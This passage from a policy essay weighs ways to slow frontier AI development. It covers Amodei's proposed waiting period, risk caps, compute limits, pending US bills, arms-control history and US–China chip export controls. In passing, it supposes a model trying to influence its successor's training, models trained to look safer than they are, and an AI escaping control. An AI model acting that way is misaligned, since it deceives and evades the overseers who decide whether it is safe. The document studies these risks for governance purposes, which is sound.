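Amodei's proposed speed limit would stop a developer from using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones for the first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to stop AI from building its successors without human involvement or understanding, but still allow the routine coding help it has given for years. The AI Futures Project suggests a wait of about nine months. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, and Amodei has said it could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

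Auditors would need to know when a model finished training and what the company was using it for. The date is easy to establish, but deciding whether a task counts as AI research takes judgement. *Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Anthropic still allows safety and security work during its wait, so a company that copied this rule could describe capability research as safety research. It could also release many small improvements and argue that none was significant enough to start the wait.

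Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. They assume that the wait applies to every small improvement, so they don't account for the second kind of evasion. Gould and Bostock found a similar effect on a later milestone, with a 60-day wait delaying superintelligence by 126 days.

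The waiting period would be a small burden if AI helped only modestly in building AI, so people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming have less reason to oppose it. It would also encourage companies to release models to the public before using them for research, which would give outsiders time to find faults.

Unlike a batch auction, a waiting period preserves most of the reward for being first, because a company that finishes training a month before its rival can also start using its model for research a month earlier. A rule closer to a batch auction would let companies start using new models for research only on fixed dates, say once a quarter. Finishing a day early would then rarely decide who was first. But a company that valued every extra day of lead would still gain as much on average from finishing a day early, because one time in 90 that day would put it a whole quarter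 ahead.

### A cap on assessed risk

A cap on assessed risk would target danger directly, whereas pauses, compute shares and waiting periods limit things that regulators hope are related to danger. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an irreversible disaster. The government would combine their estimates and require every company to stay below a limit, such as the AI Futures Project's example of 1 per cent a month.

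The figure comes from the worked example that Gan also used, an 18-month takeoff with a 75 per cent chance of disaster. The project supposes that regulation could cut this chance to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1 per cent risk every month, the total risk would be 42 per cent over 18 months and 60 per cent over 30 months. A monthly limit therefore has to fall as takeoff gets longer, or slowing down will increase the total risk. The project admits that the risk in its example is enormously high compared with US aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

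This rule sets no fixed delay. A company with strong evidence of safety could move quickly, while one that caught its model trying to influence the training of its successor would have to withdraw it or fix the problem. Companies would have a reason to use safer methods even if these needed ten times as much computing power. They would also have a reason to press the assessors for low estimates of risk, or to train models to look safer than they are. Nobody could easily show that an estimate was too low, because the disaster can happen only once.

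### Metered compute or judged risk

In the summer of 2026 the AI Futures Project thought a risk cap was probably the best system, given enough preparation. By December Lifland was arguing for limits on research compute and citing a newer post by the project, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use. Amodei still prefers rules tied to safety. The last of his five principles for legislation would block companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capability levels unless their safety and security have improved to match.

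The AI Futures Project itself made a good case against fixed compute shares. The extra time these shares provide comes mostly while AI is still fairly weak, but time is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI can do more of the safety research. A risk cap could let companies move quickly at first and slow them down later.

A risk cap is hard to apply because experts disagree too much about the risk. An assessor who expects a 75 per cent chance of disaster over 18 months, spread evenly over three companies, would put each company's average risk at about 2.5 per cent a month. One who expects a 10 per cent chance would put it at about 0.2 per cent. If the limit were 1 per cent a month, the first assessor would order a drastic slowdown at the same company where the second would order no change. Compute limits are the better choice for now because an auditor can measure compute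 without settling that disagreement. Risk caps should replace them if assessors working independently begin to reach similar estimates.

The two approaches can also work together. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on a company's total research compute, a tax on compute below the cap that rises with use, and a limit on any single training run in case a company evades the cap. The caps are for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as an AI that escapes control, while the tax is for gradual harms that people need time to adapt to.

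### What existing rules and bills limit

The rules already in force hardly touch speed.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirements | Does it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents | No |
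| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Outside evaluators, audits and board oversight | No |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill in Congress | Evaluation by independent organisations, with no binding federal safety standards | Only if the government blocks a model |
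| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Only by delaying or refusing a release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards and liability | Yes, if the regulator uses its power to do so |

The EU AI Act has the strongest penalties of the rules in force, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models. But it mainly governs models that companies put on the European market, so a developer that manages the risks can advance as quickly as it likes. The state laws rely on disclosure. Anthropic supported several of them, but wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient".

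As Gan concluded, the White House Accord would not slow the race, but the government has since made one part of it more definite. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the government's task force on superintelligence gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

Congress moved slowly for most of 2026. Two Republicans introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July with Democratic support. It would have required audits and incident reports. It would also have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Senators' proposals included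 a kill switch for AI from John Kennedy and a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of the Senate proposals.

The three proposals before Congress in December go much further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. MONITOR would require a licence to release a model. This could leave a company free to use an unreleased model to build the next one, which could accelerate progress. SAFE would have government evaluators test models before internal use as well.

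SAFE is also the first of these bills to address pace directly. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, could hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or to limits on what goes into developing a model, such as a compute cap. Hashim and colleagues think the center's power to require human oversight would, in effect, let it ban fully automated AI research.

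Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, models will by then complete tasks 32 times as long as they can today. The Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, so for the first year and a half the government could order a halt but would have few ways to slow development. The draft has one Republican supporter, and Congress has passed none of the three.

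Amodei's framework covers only companies at or near the frontier. It would set a speed limit and safety thresholds, require testing and embedded evaluators, and make companies assess risks before they train or internally deploy a new frontier model. The government could stop internal training as well as public releases. SAFE comes closest to including all these measures.

### A request to pause one kind of research

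Governments can also ask for restraint without a law. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in encryption. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* adds that the agency wanted any further work to be done by a small team in contact with it. Hashim and colleagues report that the NSA also called for "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards.

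The companies answered on 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They announced no pause. They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

The request concerned a subject of research, not the pace of AI. Such a narrow limit gives up few of AI's benefits, and two companies can respond to it within days. But a general-purpose model that is good at mathematics may find the same weaknesses in encryption for somebody else, so a pause at two companies would mainly give people time to replace vulnerable systems. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing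 research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

### Regulatory capture

Karpf accepts that Amodei may be sincere but objects to letting him set the pace, since his company is winning the race and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. The leader in a race has an interest in a rule that keeps every company in its current position.

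Some rules would protect the leading company more than others. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and its rival has 50. If each could use only 15 per cent of its compute for capability research, they would have 15 and 7.5 units for it, so the leader would still have twice as much. A flat limit of 7.5 units would bring the leader down to its rival's level. A waiting period that covers only models more capable than any before them would also restrict mainly the leader, and companies behind it could keep using their best models. Someone who suspects Anthropic of seeking protection therefore has more reason to worry about a percentage cap on compute than about the waiting period that Amodei proposes.

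Amodei's other requests don't fit the accusation well either. Mowshowitz quotes him as wanting federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and as rejecting any protection from lawsuits for companies that comply. A company trying to protect itself would normally ask for the opposite on both points. Even so, testing and audits cost money, and a company that helps write the tests will find them easier to pass.

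Companies can also capture regulation by preventing it. The firms that profit from fast trading have billions of dollars at stake in keeping the present rules, and no AI law would end that kind of influence. Excluding AI companies from the debate would silence those that want stricter rules along with those that want none. Requiring AI companies to publish their compute figures would help outsiders judge how much each proposal would burden its supporters.

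### Relocation

A developer might respond to a strict law by moving abroad. Some biologists did this in 1978, when several teams were racing to produce human insulin in bacteria. The Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert took a team to a British military laboratory because American rules on human DNA required more secure facilities than they could get at home. Genentech and its partners stayed in California and built the gene from chemicals, a method the strictest rules didn't cover. They produced insulin first, so avoiding the strictest rules at home worked better than leaving the country.

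A frontier developer would find it much harder to move than a few biologists did, because it would have to take its compute with it or build new data centres. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, points out that frontier AI needs large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments considerable leverage. A US law could also apply to any company that sells AI in the United States, wherever it trains its models. Inspectors would still struggle to see research inside a foreign data centre, so the threat of losing American customers deters unsafe products better than secret projects.

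Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about both domestic and international rules, but more hopeful about domestic ones. Relocation matters most if another country offers developers chips, electricity and protection from foreign inspectors, which a domestic law alone can't prevent.

### Abuse by the government

A government that can stop an AI company can also use that power for its own ends, such as punishing a company that criticised it or letting a favoured one go ahead. The AI Futures Project considers risk caps the most vulnerable to this abuse, because a biased assessor can always defend a high estimate as honest judgement. Compute limits are harder to abuse because the same percentage applies to every company, and if officials take a bribe to ignore a violation, the records can show it.

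Amodei wants the government to follow a defined administrative process when it blocks a model, so that it can't make arbitrary decisions in secret. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He still supports giving the government the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's safety against their own profits.

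Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that too much regulation would do far less harm than too little. She expects most mistakes to slow AI unintentionally, and thinks people would resume development if AI proved worth having. This is a good answer to the worry that a clumsy law might delay useful products, but a weaker one to the worry about abuse, since officials who decide which companies may build the most powerful AI could gain control over it without slowing it at all.

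SAFE would give a regulator wide discretion over the pace of development. Congress could limit that discretion by requiring the regulator to set the same bounds for every frontier developer, publish its reasons and defend them in court. It could also make the regulator's powers expire unless Congress renewed them. These safeguards would slow the regulator somewhat in an emergency. The halting orders could cover emergencies if they lapsed after a few weeks unless a court approved them.

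## What agreements between rival states have restrained

A US law can't stop a laboratory in another country, so a government that wants a foreign rival to hold back usually has to offer to hold back too. Rival governments seldom agree to this, although both could save money without becoming weaker relative to each other. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion and ask why states so rarely agree to spend less.

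### Why inspection can prevent an agreement

Rival governments rarely agree to limit arms, and Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete. A government could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors go anywhere, but governments refuse because inspectors also see things that would help an attacker. A team that checks a base for banned missiles also learns how well defended the base is. An agreement therefore needs inspections thorough enough to deter cheating, but not so revealing that the inspecting side would do better to attack or to start arming.

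Invented figures show how these two requirements can conflict in their model. Suppose a state that arms in secret has a 10 per cent chance of success each year, spends 1 on the attempt and gains 60 if it succeeds. Cheating is then worth 0.1 × 60 − 1, or 5, on average. The agreement saves the two sides a total of 20, so the rival can offer at most 20 as a reward for compliance. The state loses this reward if its arming is exposed, either by success or by inspectors. A reward of 20 is enough to deter cheating if the chance of exposure is at least 5/20, or 25 per cent. Success exposes 10 per cent of attempts, so inspectors must catch about 17 per cent of the unsuccessful ones to reach that threshold.

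If arming is twice as likely to succeed, cheating is worth 11, and inspectors have to catch 44 per cent. Suppose that inspections that catch more than 40 per cent would reveal so much that an attack became worthwhile. The two states could then agree to limit the slower weapon but not the faster one.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. Inspectors needed to see inside Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. But Saddam also lived there, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams, so letting inspectors in could have exposed him to attack. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

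States have found two ways to verify agreements without exposing many of their secrets. They can limit only what they can observe from outside, or they can design inspections that reveal very little. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. One Soviet factory made both a banned missile and a permitted one that looked similar. American engineers developed a sensor for the factory gate that could tell the two apart without revealing the permitted missile's design.

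The theory is better at explaining which weapons states limit than when they limit them. Battleships were easy to observe before 1914, yet the Anglo-German naval race ended without a treaty. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that two governments have to be open to a deal in principle before the difficulty of verifying it matters.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

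After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning larger battleships. Japan spent nearly a third of its government budget on its navy in 1921. That November the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries scrap 66 battleships and battlecruisers, some of them unfinished, totalling 1.88 million tons. In February 1922 the three countries signed a treaty with France and Italy that kept the principle of Hughes's proposal with changes to the details.

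| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five countries agreed to limit new battleships to 35,000 tons each and to start almost none for ten years. Japan had asked for seven tons of battleships for every ten American tons, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew it would settle for six. Japan accepted six, and in return the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific.

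The treaty did not provide for inspectors. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, and according to Coe and Vaynman, American officials considered it "easy to count and difficult to hide". The same governments also discussed limits on armies and aircraft, but a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so checking would have required inspectors. The British Admiralty opposed this because inspectors might discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

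Naval competition moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but put no limit on how many a country could build. By the end of 1928 Britain had started 15 of these heavy cruisers, including two for Australia, and Japan had started 12. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, capped their number. Japan then built "light" cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns and later refitted them with 8-inch guns. It declared these ships at 8,500 tons, although they weighed considerably more.

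The treaty was fairly effective while its limits lasted. Apart from two ships that it allowed Britain, none of the five countries started a new battleship until France did in December 1932. But Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and their influence grew during the 1930s. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. A year later Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons.

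### SALT I

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of missiles and bombers. A freeze would have required inspections, which Soviet officials rejected and some American officials privately disliked. Spy satellites then improved enough to count missile silos. Coe and Vaynman think this is why the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) succeeded in 1972 where the earlier proposal had failed.

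The talks produced an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The United States could have up to 1,054 silos and other land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles and 710 submarine tubes, while the Soviet Union could have about 1,600 and 950. The Americans could accept lower numbers partly because they had more bombers and better missiles. Each side used its own satellites to check the other and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

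Satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside a missile's nose cone, and the agreement didn't limit warheads. The United States had begun putting several warheads on individual missiles in 1970. By the late 1970s, it had put three on each of 550 land-based missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles. If each older missile is counted as carrying one warhead, the US missile force went from 1,710 warheads to more than 7,000 without adding launchers. The Soviet Union began putting multiple warheads on its own missiles in the mid-1970s.

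This displacement probably made the race more dangerous. In Jervis's terms, the new missiles gave attack the advantage. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses two missiles to destroy one, so striking first puts it at a disadvantage. If each carries ten, one missile can destroy five silos containing fifty warheads.

The United States and the Soviet Union continued to observe the interim agreement after it expired in 1977. They then largely kept to its successor, SALT II, although the US Senate never approved it. In 1986 the United States announced that it would no longer be bound by either agreement. START I, a treaty signed in 1991, finally cut the number of warheads and used inspectors to check compliance.

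SALT I also produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. It allowed each side 200 interceptors across two sites, reduced in 1974 to 100 at one site. Without large defences to overcome, each side had less reason to build more missiles. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature six weeks before the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I. It prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, but allows research on vaccines and other defenses.

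The Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto action. A laboratory that grows anthrax for a vaccine looks much like one that grows it for a weapon, and satellite images don't show the difference.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme. From about 1973 it moved much of the work into Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian medicines. At its height, the whole programme employed some 60,000 people. Soviet officials may have assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and they had no way to check.

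In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

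The convention is still in force. Its members negotiated over adding inspections from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspectors would miss cheating and might expose biodefence and drug-industry secrets. This is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, though this time the United States had the secrets to protect.

### The Montreal Protocol

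The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Producers competed for customers, so a producer that stopped making CFCs alone would have lost sales to the others, though no country was racing to make the most CFCs.

The first version of the Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. Later amendments required them to phase out CFCs completely by 1996, with a few exemptions, and gave developing countries until 2010. World production of CFCs fell from roughly a million tonnes in 1986 to less than a tenth of that by the mid-2000s.

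Three things made the agreement attractive to join. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later had to stop selling CFCs to them and importing their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, so each new member made it more expensive to stay outside. Richer members paid for a fund, which has spent more than $4 billion, to help poorer members convert their factories. Chemical companies could also see how to make substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits in 1986 and, like the Staffordshire potters, preferred a rule that also bound its competitors.

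Members of the Montreal Protocol report their own production and trade, but scientists can also measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical once used in foam, had been rising since about 2012, although members reported almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities took action against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

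Industry switched mainly to two groups of substitutes. The first still damaged the ozone layer, though less, so the protocol later set dates for phasing it out. The second didn't harm ozone but included powerful greenhouse gases, so members agreed in 2016 to cut those gases too. The protocol is still in force, every member of the United Nations takes part, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

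Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol eventually banned nearly all uses of the substances it covered, including CFCs, so inspectors seldom had to judge how someone intended to use them. Coe and Vaynman suggest that states between the wars could similarly have made armies easier to limit by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. That would have required far too great a sacrifice, whereas a ban on CFCs was feasible because refrigerators could use other coolants.

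### After New START

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range, or strategic, nuclear weapons. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed launchers and 800 launchers in total. Inspectors visited each country's bases, but the counting rules could understate the number of warheads. The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* explains that each bomber counted as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry.

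Inspections under the New START nuclear treaty stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped exchanging data, citing American support for Ukraine. Yet the treaty's limits mostly held. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes US assessments that Russia carried out no large-scale activity above the limits, although it may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number in 2024.

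New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year. Donald Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Six days after the expiry, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. This promise has no treaty or inspections behind it.

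American officials wanted a broader deal covering Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. China replied that the two larger powers should make cuts first. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), that Washington had declined to hold talks in the current conditions.

Either country could now expand its deployed arsenal quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States has up to 800 weapons available for its bombers and could load hundreds of them within days or weeks. It could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. If both loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double.

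The American government may not want to expand its strategic nuclear arsenal. Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes a strategy review that would give less weight to destroying enemy nuclear forces, a goal that has long driven demand for more strategic weapons. The review also puts more emphasis on short-range weapons, which New START never covered.

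On 19 November the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. They set no timetable either, and Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

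### Whether states sign only what they already wanted

Sceptics argue that treaties record what governments had already decided to do. Citing the strategist Colin Gray's book *House of Cards*, the US think tank NIPP (2026) doubts that hostile states will ever limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. It adds that Washington tends to overlook violations to preserve an agreement. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom similarly argued that states may comply with most treaties simply because most require little of them.

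The objection does not distinguish between two different wishes. A government may want to stop building battleships whatever its rivals do, in which case a treaty adds nothing, or it may want to stop only if they stop too. A treaty that gets two states out of a prisoner's dilemma gives them something they wanted but could not have had without it.

An agreement counts against the objection only if a state gave up something it would otherwise have kept. The middle column below is partly guesswork, since nobody can observe what would have happened without a treaty.

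| Agreement | What states would probably have done anyway | What the treaty added |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Built fewer battleships as money ran short | Scrapping by all sides at once, and a fixed ratio |
| SALT I, limits on launchers | The United States would have built few new launchers, the Soviet Union more | A ceiling on Soviet launchers, and protection for satellites |
| SALT I, ABM Treaty | Built some defences, though the US Congress was reluctant to pay | Very small defences on both sides for three decades |
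| Biological Weapons Convention | The United States had renounced these weapons in 1969, while the Soviet Union wanted to keep them | A legal standard, but little restraint on the Soviet programme |
| Montreal Protocol | The United States would have cut CFCs, while poorer countries would have used more | Trade penalties, money and a common timetable |

The Montreal Protocol is the strongest case against the view that treaties only commit states to what they would have done anyway. That view is right about the United States, whose officials estimated that cutting CFCs would be worth far more than it cost even if no other country followed. But the treaty changed the incentives for China and India, which expected to need many more refrigerators and had contributed little to the problem. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after other members agreed to create a fund to help developing countries pay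 for the switch away from CFCs.

The Washington treaty also counts against the objection, though less clearly. All three leading navies were short of money, but none had stopped building on its own. The US Navy halted work on the battleship *Washington* when it was about three quarters complete and later sank it as a target. A country that had already decided to stop would probably have done so before paying for most of a ship.

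SALT I gives the sceptics more support. It limited launchers, which the United States no longer needed in larger numbers, but not warheads, which it was adding. The ABM Treaty was a stronger restraint. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) finds that President Nixon's negotiators used it to pursue disarmament, stability and American advantage all at once. A state can therefore sign an agreement partly for selfish reasons and still accept a limit that binds it.

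The sceptics are largely right about the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States had already decided to give up its biological weapons before it signed, and the Soviet Union wanted the weapons and kept them. But what states wanted doesn't explain why this case differed from the others, since the Soviet Union also wanted more missile launchers and accepted a limit on them. The difference is that it could hide a laboratory from other countries but couldn't hide a missile silo.

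### Judging a proposed agreement

The questions below apply to both AI treaties and warhead limits. The first four matter most, because a bad answer to any of them can make an agreement worthless from the start. Bad answers to the others tend to weaken it over several years.

1. Would each party prefer joint restraint to a joint race, on these terms? They needn't be on good terms. War on the Rocks finds that arms control is possible even when relations are tense. An offer that costs something, such as access for inspectors, is better evidence than a joint declaration.

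2. Can each party detect a breach by itself? If it needs inspectors, list what else they would see. A neutral inspectorate or a narrow sensor may help, provided both sides trust that it reports every violation and leaks nothing else.

3. Can the others respond before a breach pays off? Add the time needed to notice a violation to the time needed to answer it. For a battleship the total was shorter than the building time. Weapons that a state can load onto bombers within days leave much less room for error.

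4. Can inspectors distinguish what the agreement bans from what it allows? Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, observe that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. They argue that limits are hardest to agree when the two look alike and the technology runs through the whole economy and the armed forces, because inspectors then need to see nearly everything. A ban on both uses is easier to check, but is realistic only if civilians have a substitute.

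5. Where will the effort go instead? Name the nearest thing the agreement leaves free, and ask whether a race in that would be safer. Extra cruisers were a tolerable result. Extra warheads on each missile were not. If the answer is unclear, the parties need a way to extend the limits quickly.

6. Who stays outside, and what would make them join? Trade penalties work only if members control enough of the market. A two-party deal may hold for a while if the third party is far behind, but somebody has to decide in advance how large that party can grow before the limits change.

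7. What happens after a small violation? If the only possible response is to leave, members will tend to ignore minor cheating. They need a place to raise complaints in private and a penalty they would actually be willing to impose.

8. What replaces the agreement when it ends? A long notice period gives the others time to prepare. A fixed expiry date is useful for a temporary measure, but negotiators should start on the successor well before then, while the inspectors are still at work.

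## Whether the United States and China can restrain AI development together

The usual objection to slowing American AI companies is that Chinese companies would overtake them. On this view, the world would get the same dangerous AI slightly later, from an authoritarian state beyond the reach of American law. Donald Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Whether the United States would lose its lead by slowing down depends on how large the lead is and how fast Chinese developers could advance without new American work to copy.

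### How much time the lead can buy

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped. This assumes that Chinese developers would have no new American algorithms to copy and no new American models to distill, meaning to train their own models on the answers of better ones. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think an American pause would gain only about six months.

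The two estimates have different consequences for an American slowdown. Suppose the lead is six months of American progress and China would take twelve months to cover that distance without copying. Chinese developers would then advance at half the American pace on their own. If US companies slowed to half speed, Chinese companies could close in by copying but would struggle to pass them. If China could cover the same distance in six months without copying, the United States would eventually lose its lead under any lasting slowdown.

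The AI Futures Project argues that US companies are far from able to protect their models against a determined state, so if they race to superhuman AI, China could steal it almost immediately. Slowing down might leave the United States with a larger lead when the lead matters most, but only if companies use the time to improve security, as Anthropic says it is doing with its six-week delay.

On these estimates, the United States could slow down alone for up to about a year. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could allow a slowdown of years, and potentially decades.

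### Chips as a limit on China

China is much further behind in compute than in models. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* reports that the AI Futures Project's scenario for a deal between the two countries starts with the United States holding 80 per cent of the world's AI compute and China 8 per cent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. The data centre has quadrupled in size since June 2025, but Epoch AI expects slower growth from here, to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

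Part of the gap between the two countries comes from American export controls. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, though it has loosened and tightened the rules several times. The controls are an external restraint that works through an internal limit, because they make compute scarcer for Chinese developers. They do not require the Chinese government's agreement.

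The best evidence that export controls work is how few chips China makes. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. In another analysis, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying these ratios gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

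Foreign sales could close much of that gap. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so three million of them would have 37 times the capacity of Horinger.

The evidence against export controls on chips is that Chinese models are only months behind American ones. Scher and colleagues report that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If Chinese developers trained with a tenth of the compute their American rivals used, that alone would put them about two years behind. Copying and careful engineering, which the controls don't stop, may make up the difference.

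The controls also encourage Chinese firms to replace Western chips with domestic ones. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times expect further curbs to push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for those chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. The controls therefore probably slow China now but help build a chip industry that foreign governments cannot later cut off.

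For people who want AI development to be safer as well as led by the United States, export controls are valuable mainly because they provide time. A longer lead makes it safer for the United States to slow its own companies. If it uses the time to race harder, the controls won't have made AI development any safer.

### What the two governments have agreed

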